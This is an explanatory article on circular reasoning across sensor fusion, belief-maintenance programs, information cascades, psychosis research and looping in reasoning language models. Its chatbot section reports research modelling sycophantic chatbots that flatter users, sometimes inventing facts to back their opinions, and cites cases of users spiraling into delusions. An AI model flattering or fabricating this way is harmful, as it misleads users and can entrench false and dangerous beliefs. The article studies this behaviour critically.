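| 2 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 2 m |
| 10 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.1% | 1 cm |

After ten exchanges, the trackers give almost no weight to their sensors. Engineers call a program that combines measurements in this way a filter, and say it diverges when its estimate drifts from the truth while its calculated error stays small. Real filters add some variance at each step to allow for the van's movement, which slows the process.

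Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated a similar situation in which a car and a truck tracked a van approaching a junction and repeatedly shared their estimates. Combining the estimates as if they were independent worked fairly well at first. But when the van turned left, the car's estimate overshot the turn, because the filter had underestimated its own error and gave the new measurements too little weight. A more cautious rule for combining estimates, explained in a later section, did not have this problem. This is one simulated example, but Forsling and colleagues consider it typical.

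The trackers could avoid the error by recording the source of every measurement. Forsling and colleagues point out that this quickly becomes impossible when many vehicles, pedestrians and ground stations process data and pass on only their conclusions. Two trackers can also share errors without communicating. If the van swerves unexpectedly, both predictions will be wrong in the same direction, and combining them as independent estimates will again make the result look too certain.

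### Beliefs that justify each other

Circular support can also occur in a program that doesn't use probabilities. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, gives an example from a program that solves problems in steps and records its reasons for each belief. The program believes that *x* + *y* = 4, and then the following happens:

1. The program learns that *x* = 1. It concludes that *y* = 3 and records the reason.
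2. The source for *x* = 1 withdraws it, but another source reports that *y* = 3. The program now concludes that *x* = 1 and records that reason too.
3. The second source withdraws its report.

Nothing outside the program now supports either value. But if the program only checks that each belief has a reason it currently accepts, it will keep both, because *x* = 1 follows from *y* = 3 and *y* = 3 follows from *x* = 1. Doyle therefore requires "well-founded support", a proof that leads back to the program's starting assumptions without circling. By this test, the program should drop both beliefs.

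The program keeps both beliefs after their evidence is gone, though neither grows stronger, because the program either accepts a claim or does not. A loop with a gain of 1 also keeps a belief after someone withdraws the original evidence, because the log-odds already circulating in the loop never shrink. With a gain of 0.5, the remaining log-odds halve on each pass.

Doyle says that circles of reasons arise routinely, for example whenever two statements are equivalent, so a program can't simply leave them out. An equation relating *x* and *y* can justify deriving *y* from *x* on one occasion and *x* from *y* on another. Other circles involve default assumptions. If a program assumes that a meeting is on Tuesday unless it believes that it is on Wednesday, and vice versa, then it must believe one or the other, but the rules don't determine which. Some circles have no consistent solution, such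 as a rule to believe a claim only when there is no reason to believe it, and Doyle treats these as programming errors.

Two claims can legitimately support each other when each also has its own evidence. Two independent positive surveys of the same field each make it more likely that the other is accurate, and together they justify 90% confidence that the field has oil. A prospector with one survey and a loop gain of 0.5 reaches the same figure. We can't detect his mistake from his confidence alone, so we have to find out where his evidence came from.

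### Crowds that stop revealing what they know

A group can settle on a wrong answer even if no one counts evidence twice. In an information cascade, people sensibly follow those who chose before them, so their choices stop revealing what they privately know. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a well-known model of this herding in 1992.

Suppose diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, A and B, that look equally popular. Each diner has a private tip about which is better, and tips are right two times out of three, so a tip favours its restaurant by 2:1. Diners can see earlier choices but not each other's tips. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own tip.

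If the first two diners both choose A, the third can infer that both had tips for A, which together favour it by 4:1. Even if the third diner's own tip is for B, the odds are 2:1 for A, so the third diner goes to A. The fourth diner learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone who follows. If the first two diners choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. Two wrong tips in a row have a probability of 1/9 and two right ones have a probability of 4/9, so one crowd in five ends up at the worse restaurant. If a hundred diners had pooled their tips, they would almost certainly have found the better one.

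These diners ignore their private evidence, but they don't overcount public evidence. After a hundred people have chosen A, a newcomer still treats the crowd as two tips, with odds of 4:1. A food critic with evidence of 8:1 for B would go to B. But a newcomer who counted every customer as an independent tip would put the odds for A at 2<sup>100</sup>:1, and no critic could change their mind. That newcomer is double counting, like the diners in an earlier section who treated ratings they had influenced as fresh opinions. Both kinds of reasoning can fill the same restaurant, and the best way to tell the two crowds apart is to see how they respond to strong new evidence.

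### A chatbot that agrees

Two parties are enough to form a loop if one repeats the other's opinion. Chatbots often do this because companies train them partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly. In 2025 several researchers suggested that this habit, called sycophancy, could turn a vague suspicion into a firm belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

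In their model, a user starts at even odds on a question such as whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. Each round goes as follows:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
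3. The chatbot reports on one of them. Sometimes it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. The rest of the time it flatters the user by giving whatever reply best supports her opinion, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked a fact at random and reported it truthfully.

She counts each reply as evidence of 60:40, or 1.5:1, so a surplus of only 12 replies on the false side makes her 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous. But a flattering reply depends only on what she said, and would be the same if the truth were the opposite. Like the photocopy, it should count as 1:1.

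Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery and counted how many users ever became 99% confident of the falsehood. Hardly any did when the chatbot never flattered, but half did when it always flattered, because the user's early statements determined whether she moved toward the truth or the falsehood. Flattery in one reply in ten measurably raised the rate. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up replies at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It misled users too, but less often at every level, so the loop causes harm beyond that of the false statements.

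### True facts, chosen to please

One proposed remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which ones. False beliefs became less common, but they still increased with flattery.

Suppose the user in the model wrongly says that vaccines are dangerous. A chatbot that picks a fact at random supports her 40% of the time. One that always flatters her can support her unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so it supports her 64% of the time. She still counts each reply as 1.5:1 evidence, so on average she moves away from the truth. If she knew that the chatbot always flattered her, she would give its support less weight, because a supportive fact is available 84% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 64% if they are safe, a ratio of only 1.31:1.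 She would also give more weight to a reply that contradicted her, because the chatbot does this only when neither fact supports her. That happens 36% of the time if vaccines are safe and 16% if they are dangerous, a ratio of 2.25:1 in favour of safety. With these corrections, she would on average move towards the truth.

The user's error with the truthful chatbot is closer to confirmation bias than to double counting, because the chatbot never gives her the same fact twice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice or remember evidence that supports what one already believes. A person with this bias may count every piece of evidence exactly once but see an unrepresentative sample. Double counting requires no such preference, since a prospector who hopes to find no oil can still be misled by counting a photocopy as new evidence. The truthful chatbot selects the evidence for the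 user, but the process still reinforces itself because her belief determines which facts she sees next.

### Knowing about the flattery

In another version of the model, the user knows that the chatbot might be flattering her and how the flattery works, but she has to estimate from the replies how often it happens. Chandra and colleagues found far fewer false beliefs among such users. When a chatbot that could make things up flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies, false beliefs were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that users stopped trusting the chatbot. The truthful chatbot misled these users more often than the one that could lie, probably because a slanted choice of facts is harder to detect.

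If a user starts at even odds and her assumptions are correct, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% confident of a falsehood to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. This limit does not protect the uninformed user, who wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues describe her as an ideal Bayesian, but she is ideal only in how she updates, and updating correctly does not fix her false assumption. Even small rates matter for a popular product, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

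These simulations show that flattery could cause false confidence even when users reason logically, but not how often it does so in real users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some evidence from an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as giving people evidence that confirmed their guesses. In both cases, people became more confident but came no closer to discovering the rule.

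Evidence about severe cases comes mainly from reports by users and journalists. Chandra and colleagues cite a support group, the Human Line Project, that has recorded almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. In 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family. We can't use such reports to estimate how common the problem is or to separate flattery from other causes, such as isolation or lack of sleep. Torres came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral, so real users may benefit less from a warning than the informed user in the model.

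## Circular inference in perception and psychosis

In 2013 Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed that a brain can feed its own beliefs back to itself as if they were evidence, much as a flattering chatbot does with a user's opinions. They developed this theory, called circular inference, to explain schizophrenia, an illness that can cause hallucinations, delusions (false beliefs) and disorganised thinking.

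### Echoes between brain areas

The theory treats perception as a combination of sensory evidence and prior expectations. Brain areas close to the senses pass evidence up to areas that interpret it, and those areas pass expectations back down. Someone walking home at dusk might see a dark shape by a gate and half expect it to be her neighbour. Her brain has to combine what she sees with what she expects without confusing the two.

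In *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) explain how circular inference could arise in the brain. Most long-range connections in the brain are excitatory, so activity in one area tends to provoke activity in the next, which then feeds back to the first. Inhibitory signals, which quieten nerve cells, normally cancel activity that is only returning to its source. They do the same job as the rule in belief propagation that stops a node from sending a neighbour's information back to that neighbour. If inhibition is too weak, the signal reverberates and the brain counts it again.

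The theory distinguishes two kinds of loop:

- In a descending loop, an expectation travels down, passes for sensory evidence and comes back up. The walker sees what she expects. Because she half expects her neighbour, the shape looks like him, and she takes the resemblance as confirmation.
- In an ascending loop, sensory evidence travels up and comes back down as an expectation. The walker expects what she sees. A faint resemblance makes her expect her neighbour, and she then treats that expectation as a separate reason to think it is him.

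### The model in log-odds

Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues (2021), in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, write out the model for a question with two possible answers. *L*<sub>s</sub> is the log-odds from the senses, *L*<sub>p</sub> is the log-odds from prior expectations, and *L*<sub>c</sub> is the person's final confidence. An ideal reasoner adds them:

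*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L*<sub>s</sub> + *L*<sub>p</sub>.

A more cautious reasoner trusts each source only partly. The trust parameter *w* runs from 0.5, which means ignoring the source, to 1, which means trusting it completely. The function *F* reduces the log-odds accordingly:

*F*(*L*, *w*) = ln[(*w*e<sup>*L*</sup> + 1 − *w*) / ((1 − *w*)e<sup>*L*</sup> + *w*)].

This is the calculation that turned a 75% chance of oil in one field into a 65% chance in a second field that matched it 80% of the time. The "weighted" model applies it to each source before adding them. The circular model also adds an echo, *I*, to both sources:

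*L*<sub>c</sub> = *F*(*L*<sub>s</sub> + *I*, *w*<sub>s</sub>) + *F*(*L*<sub>p</sub> + *I*, *w*<sub>p</sub>),

*I* = *F*(*a*<sub>s</sub>*L*<sub>s</sub>, *w*<sub>s</sub>) + *F*(*a*<sub>p</sub>*L*<sub>p</sub>, *w*<sub>p</sub>).

The parameters *a*<sub>s</sub> and *a*<sub>p</sub> set the strength of the ascending and descending loops. If both are zero, only the weighted model remains. The echo is a fixed amount, so confidence does not grow without limit as it does when the loop gain is 1 or more.

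Suppose a person has no prior expectation, and the only possible loop is an ascending one with *a*<sub>s</sub> = 1. The model gives these levels of confidence:

| Correct confidence | No loop, trust 0.8 | Loop, full trust | Loop, trust 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 77% | 63% |
| 75% | 65% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 74% | 99.9% | 86% |

With full trust, the loop counts the evidence three times, once directly and once through the echo in each half of the equation, so odds of 3:1 become 27:1. With partial trust, the overcounting and underweighting nearly cancel, but the person is slightly too confident when the evidence is weak and not confident enough when it is strong. Low trust alone can only reduce confidence, so confidence that rises faster than the evidence when the evidence is weak indicates a loop.

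### The fisher task

Jardri and colleagues tested the model on 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. In the task, participants judge which of two lakes a fisher caught a red fish in. Two baskets appear for one second, and their sizes show how much the fisher prefers each lake. The lakes then appear, each containing 50 fish, with the proportions of red and black in one lake reversed in the other. Participants answer by clicking on a curved scale that runs from certainty about the left lake to certainty about the right.

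Suppose the right basket is twice as large as the left, and 80% of the fish in the right lake are red, compared with 20% in the left. The baskets give odds of 2:1 for the right lake, and catching a red fish gives odds of 4:1. Multiplying these gives the correct odds of 8:1, a probability of about 89%. Each participant completed 240 trials with different combinations.

The researchers fitted all three models to each person's answers and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The circular model did best with the lowest score, 1,220, compared with 5,293 for the weighted model and 8,464 for the ideal reasoner. In both groups, confidence rose too quickly when the evidence was weak, much more so in patients.

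Ascending loops were much stronger in patients than in healthy people, while descending loops were about equal on average. Patients also gave less weight to the baskets, perhaps partly because they forgot them. The baskets disappeared before participants answered, and people with poorer working memory gave them less weight. The loop parameters showed no such link with memory.

Doctors divide the symptoms of schizophrenia into positive ones, such as hallucinations and delusions, and negative ones, such as emotional withdrawal. Stronger ascending loops correlated with more severe positive symptoms (0.45), and with delusions in particular (0.61). Stronger descending loops correlated with more severe negative symptoms (0.51). Disorganised thinking correlated with the strength of both kinds of loop. These figures are imprecise because the sample had only 25 patients, so a measured correlation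 of 0.45 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.72.

The circular model also fitted healthy people's answers better than the weighted model did, and only a minority of healthy people answered like ideal reasoners. Some circularity therefore seems to be normal, if the model measures circularity correctly.

### Later studies of patients

*Taking others into account* (2021) tested 35 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 healthy people on a different task. Participants guessed the colour of the next marble from a jar after seeing their own sample and the guesses of four other people, who had each seen a separate sample. The circular model again fitted best. Patients overcounted their own sample and gave too little weight to other people's guesses, and neither medication nor working memory easily accounted for the results.

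This supports the finding that patients overcount direct evidence, but not the neat division of symptoms, because overcounting one's own sample was associated with negative symptoms as well as positive ones. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *fMRI study reveals enhanced top-down and bottom-up processes in schizophrenia*, asked people to identify blurred images after a hint about what they might show. Using the same model, they also found stronger bottom-up processing in patients with more negative symptoms, whereas the 2017 experiment had found stronger descending loops in such patients. Their report is a short conference abstract that gives no sample size, so it adds only a little evidence.

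In the 2021 study, patients with poorer social understanding had more trouble using other people's confidence, and this difficulty was associated with worse daily functioning. Failing to use outside evidence is not itself circular inference, but it could leave a person's own errors uncorrected.

### A cube that flips

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions, one seen from above and one from below. In *Circular inference in bistable perception*, Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues (2020) used it to look for circularity in the perception of 55 healthy people. A sound prompted them, every 1.5 seconds on average, to report which position they saw.

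People tend to see the cube from above. The researchers told one group this, another the opposite, and a third nothing. A fourth group saw a tilted cube that removed the preference. In some trials, weak or strong shading favoured one view.

For an ideal reasoner, shading that favours a view by 2:1 should double the odds of seeing it, whatever the person expects. But the shading had more effect on people given the false instruction than on those given the true one or shown the tilted cube. The circular model predicts this kind of interaction because each source contaminates the other. It fitted better than the other two models, even when the researchers left out any one participant.

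The experiment extends the theory from judgements about fish to what people see. It also suggests why one view of the cube can last for several seconds even though nothing in the drawing favours it. The brain may treat its current view as evidence that this view is correct.

However, this test of overcounting is weaker than the one in the fisher task. The proportion of red fish has an exact value, but no one knows in advance how strongly a shadow favours one view. Leptourgos and colleagues had to estimate that strength from the same answers they were trying to explain. They also fitted the models to the groups as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many individuals make circular inferences.

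### No stronger loops in autism

Researchers have also linked autism to weak inhibition. If weak inhibition is enough to cause loops, autistic people should show stronger loops. Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues tested this with an online version of the fisher task in 176 participants, 21 of whom reported an autism diagnosis.

The circular models fitted best again, but the loops were no stronger in people with more autistic traits. The researchers also compared the 21 autistic participants with 61 people who had no diagnosis and did not identify as autistic. The loop results were between 3 and 4 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, which is moderate evidence against a difference. This evidence is limited because there were few diagnosed participants, and they scored lower for autistic traits than autistic people usually do.

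The result shows that not every group with a suspected inhibition problem has stronger loops under the model. This makes the model more specific to schizophrenia but weakens the case for weak inhibition as the cause. Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues suggest that weak inhibition may be more widespread in schizophrenia, or occur in different parts of the brain. None of these behavioural experiments measured inhibition, and Leptourgos and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear evidence linking it to circular inference.

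### Other ways to get the same answers

A good fit shows that people answered as if they had counted evidence more than once, but it does not show that a signal went round a loop. Someone who overrates the fish and treats 3:1 evidence as 27:1 will give the same answer as someone who counts it three times.

Jardri and colleagues argue that unequal weighting cannot explain their results, because even fully trusted evidence is counted only once. This is true of their weighted model only because it does not allow a weight above full trust. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* points out that a brain that exaggerates the precision of its senses would also let sensory evidence dominate its expectations. Jardri and colleagues reply that the usual models of precision describe continuous quantities, such as position, and do not suit a choice between two lakes. They accept that circular inference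 can also produce a simple weighted average for continuous quantities, so an experiment on judging position might not distinguish the two accounts.

The mixing of expectations and evidence is harder to explain by weighting alone. But in the autism study, the best model was one in which each source was counted repeatedly but separately, and the two never mixed. The case for circularity in that sample therefore rests mainly on people's overreaction to weak evidence, which a distorted sense of the proportions could also produce.

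Response habits may also explain some of the results. Some patients with extreme loop values clicked near the ends of the scale even when the lakes contained equal proportions of red fish. According to the circular model, their loops amplified a tiny random signal into near certainty, but a habit of clicking at the ends would produce much the same responses. The cube experiment avoids this problem because people reported which view they saw instead of how confident they were. But when Leptourgos and colleagues let each group in that experiment differ in how sharply its beliefs turned into responses, the circular model was only marginally better.

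The fisher task has its own ambiguities. The baskets always come first, so people who favour the latest information will seem to overweight the fish. Some people may also notice which basket is larger but ignore how much larger it is, which would look like overcounting the prior.

Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues also checked whether their method could recover known loop strengths. They simulated answers using chosen values, then fitted the models to those answers. The correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.9 for trust but only 0.54 to 0.71 for the loops. The 2017 experiment had nearly twice as many trials per person, which should make recovery more accurate, but estimates of an individual's loop strength are probably still uncertain. This matters most for the claims about symptoms, which depend on ranking individual patients.

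### Hallucinations as strong expectations

A rival theory holds that people hallucinate because their expectations are too strong, so they perceive what they expect despite the evidence of their senses. Its best-known support comes from conditioned hallucinations, a method that *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026) traces to experiments in the 1940s.

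*Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes a modern version with 360 trials. People see a checkerboard with a faint tone and press a button to say whether they heard the tone. As the task goes on, the checkerboard increasingly appears without it. Everyone confidently reported some tones that were not there, but people with a history of hallucinations did so much more often. In a model of their answers, excessive reliance on prior beliefs explained the difference.

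*Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* reports a similar pattern in more than 800 adolescents and young adults. Those who reported more faces and speech in degraded images and sounds had more positive symptoms. Strong expectations could explain this, but a greater readiness to answer yes could too.

Experiments with visual illusions often suggest the opposite. Many illusions depend on expectations. For example, a hollow mask looks like a normal face because we expect faces to bulge outwards. If patients' expectations were too strong in general, such illusions should affect them more. Notredame, Pins and colleagues (2014) found in *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* that most studies reported weaker illusions in patients. In one, 15 patients judged the contrast of a patch more accurately than healthy people because its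 surroundings misled them less. Poor attention would not normally make people more accurate. But other studies found no difference or stronger illusions, and in a study of 132 patients the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for attention.

Strong expectations may also be a reasonable response to poor senses, since a person who hears badly should rely more on context. *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* (Duhamel, Mihali and Horga, 2023) used timing tasks designed to distinguish such compensation from a fault in the expectations themselves. In 40 people from the general population, those more prone to hallucinations showed a particular bias towards their expectations.

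Both theories may be partly right. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* found that early beliefs were harder to shift in people prone to psychosis, and suggested that strong expectations about general situations could coexist with weak expectations about simple sights and sounds. This would reconcile many of the results. But the theory must specify which expectations are strong and which are weak before an experiment, or it can explain almost any outcome.

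Another theory traces hallucinated voices to a person's own inner speech. When we speak, the brain normally sends a copy of the motor command to its sensory areas, which use it to predict the sound and reduce their response. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes how a faulty copy could make inner speech seem to come from someone else. If the copy counts as an expectation, then the expectation is too weak. The person mistakes their own output for outside evidence, but the theory does not require that output to circulate repeatedly.

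### What would separate the theories

Circular inference and strong expectations can give the same answer in one trial and opposite answers in another. Suppose one person expects a tone by 4:1 and counts everything once. A second has no expectation but has an ascending loop that counts sensory evidence three times. Random activity in their hearing sometimes slightly favours a tone and sometimes counts against one:

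| | Hearing favours a tone by 2:1 | Hearing counts against a tone by 2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong expectation | 8:1 for a tone | 2:1 for a tone |
| Ascending loop | 8:1 for a tone | 8:1 against a tone |

Unlike an ascending loop, a strong expectation makes a person hear a tone even when the evidence is against it. An experimenter can't observe random activity in a person's auditory system, but can vary how loud the tone is and whether the checkerboard appears. A strong expectation should increase reports of a tone mainly after the checkerboard. An ascending loop should make people overreact to small changes in loudness, whether or not the checkerboard appears.

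A descending loop is much harder to distinguish from a strong expectation. With full trust, an expectation of 2:1 that is counted three times has the same effect as an expectation of 8:1 that is counted once. *From hallucinations to synaesthesia* proposes that descending loops explain the effects of psychedelic drugs, including stronger illusions, and that ascending loops explain psychosis. Comparing the same illusions under psychedelics and in psychosis would test this proposal, but it would not show whether the expectations were counted repeatedly or were simply strong.

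To find out whether a signal returns to its source, researchers would have to follow it through the brain. Hara and colleagues found that patients had stronger top-down processing in the fusiform gyrus, which is involved in recognising objects. They also found stronger bottom-up processing in early visual areas in people with higher delusion scores. These results suggest where the imbalance lies, but they don't show whether signals returned to their source. Leptourgos and colleagues expect such echoes to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, while fMRI measures changes in blood flow over several seconds.

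## Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Researchers can see a language model's output return as input, so they can count every repetition and calculate how likely the next one is. They can only infer a loop in the brain from indirect signs, such as people's answers.

### How repetition feeds itself

Early language models often repeated the same sentence over and over. Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) describes a self-reinforcement effect, in which each repetition makes another more likely.

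*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect was usually strongest for sentences to which the model initially assigned a high probability. Models tend to write such sentences under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, as happens at a temperature of zero.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the effect in eleven open-weight models. They repeated a sentence up to 200 times and recorded the probability that each model gave to each token of another copy. After one copy, the typical token in the next already had a probability above 95%. After 200 copies, its odds ranged from about 400:1 in one model to about 66 million:1 in another (log-odds of 6 and 18).

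A model that is repeating a sentence can leave the loop at any token. Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 99%. It will write the whole sentence again with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%, and ten more times in a row with probability 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13%. If each token has a probability of 99.9%, the chance of ten more copies is 82%.

A common setting can make a loop impossible to escape. It keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 90%. Once a single token reaches 90%, it is the only one left. If this happens at every token in the sentence, the model cannot leave the loop, and Chen and Wang call the loop locked. With this setting, half of the sentences would lock after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

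A loop can run to the token limit without being locked. With the setting off and a temperature of 0.6, 53 of 360 outputs from the small model Qwen3-4B still looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under the default settings.

### Counting loops in chains of thought

Repetition became less severe as training data improved and models grew, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each temperature, each up to 30,000 tokens long. They counted a response as looping if the same string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

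These are some of the results at a temperature of zero, with a looser criterion for comparison. The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
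| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

Pipis and colleagues read responses that met only the looser criterion and found that nearly all were false alarms. In one, the model had used the same long expression several times.

The developers of the OpenThinker3 models trained them as "students" on text written by a "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. A student that learned perfectly would loop no more often than its teacher, but the smaller student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in only 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of loops.

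Harder problems also caused more loops in most models. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning family, which looped more on easy problems. These models often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

### When going back is easier than going forward

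Pipis and colleagues propose two ways errors in learning can cause loops. One arises when a model can either take the next step in a proof or go back and restate something. Going back is easy to learn, but the next step is hard to learn if the model can't tell which of several plausible steps is correct.

Suppose the training text goes back with probability *p* and otherwise takes the correct step. There are *n* possible steps, each correct equally often. A model that cannot tell these situations apart must use the same probabilities in all of them: *q*<sub>0</sub> for going back and *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>*n*</sub> for the steps. Training minimises its average loss, which is

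−*p* ln *q*<sub>0</sub> − ((1 − *p*)/*n*)(ln *q*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *q*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when *q*<sub>0</sub> = *p* and each step gets probability (1 − *p*)/*n*. The model matches how often each action occurs in the training text.

With *p* = 0.3 and five possible steps, 300 out of every 1,000 training examples go back and 140 take each of the five steps. A model that can't recognise the correct step gives it a probability of 0.14, rather than the 0.7 it would give if it could, so greedy decoding picks going back, at 0.3. If nothing relevant has changed each time the model reaches the same point, it keeps going back indefinitely.

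Greedy decoding goes back whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 17% for five steps. Looping therefore occurs only if the training text goes back fairly often. This may be why many models trained only to follow instructions loop less than reasoning models, whose training text contains much more restating and backtracking.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model to find routes on maps. Each map had a start, a junction and five branches, one of which led to the goal. At each point, the training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumped back to the start. The model did not learn to recognise the right branch. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches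 were shorter, the model learned to choose correctly and did not loop.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on an AIME problem that pairs up twelve letters to make six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is its pair in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the output off just before the final loop and had each model continue it five times with greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, never did. They also generated 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. By GPT-5's assessment, only one of the student's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

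### The same mistake at every visit

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second map experiment, each training route followed one of five branches, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if the branch was wrong. A perfect student would give each branch a 20% probability. Suppose a real one gives 21% to one branch and slightly less to the others. Even with this small error, greedy decoding will pick that branch every time, unless the error changes between visits.

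The errors tended to persist. The model's first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and its second choice on 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model can't have repeated it by copying its own earlier action. On average, the model went down its most-visited branch about 12 times. It reached the goal in 44% of tests, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested.

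OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated a mistake of this kind while counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It calculated that the four digits in odd positions and the four in even positions must each add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It detected the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. When QwQ-32B continued from the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five attempts.

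In both AIME examples, the model also became more certain of its next token once the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first map experiment by making one training route in 1,000 an endless loop between the start and the junction. The model then became almost certain to go back once it had done so many times. Without those routes, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down. A few very repetitive pages in a model's training text might therefore be enough to teach it to continue a repetition. (Pipis and colleagues later reran the map experiments to correct a training error, and these are the corrected results.)

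### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, designed a set of problems called LoopBench to provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks:

- long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which improves an estimate step by step;
- puzzles with many dependent steps: the Tower of Hanoi, truth-tellers and liars, path planning and logical paradoxes.

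One problem is to calculate 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 decimal places. In another, 30 people stand in a circle and each claims that exactly two of the next three are lying.

Duan and colleagues distinguish number loops, in which the model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. They ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6 and used the default settings for Gemini and Claude, with reasoning switched on:

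| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

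Number loops were also common in models without reasoning training, but statement loops were rare. Qwen3-8B had 10.4% statement loops, while the version without further training had 1.7%.

Correct answers can contain repeating digits, as in 1/7 = 0.142857142857…. Duan and colleagues count a number loop only if the repetition exceeds 500 tokens, since they say no LoopBench problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their published examples asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. If a model writes one digit per token, the criterion would count that answer as a loop. Some of the reported number loops may therefore be correct answers.

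### How a loop starts and keeps going

Duan and colleagues found that statement loops tend to begin when a model can't solve a problem but keeps trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent just before the loop, and the model gives them more attention. Duan and colleagues treat this shift in attention as a cause of the loop, but it could also be a symptom, since a stuck model would probably write "Wait" more often anyway. Number loops usually begin in calculations that produce a long run of similar digits.

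Once repetition begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, falls sharply. For example, if one token has a probability of 99.9% and another has the rest, entropy is only about 0.01 bits. The model's internal state also becomes nearly identical each time it reaches the same word in the loop.

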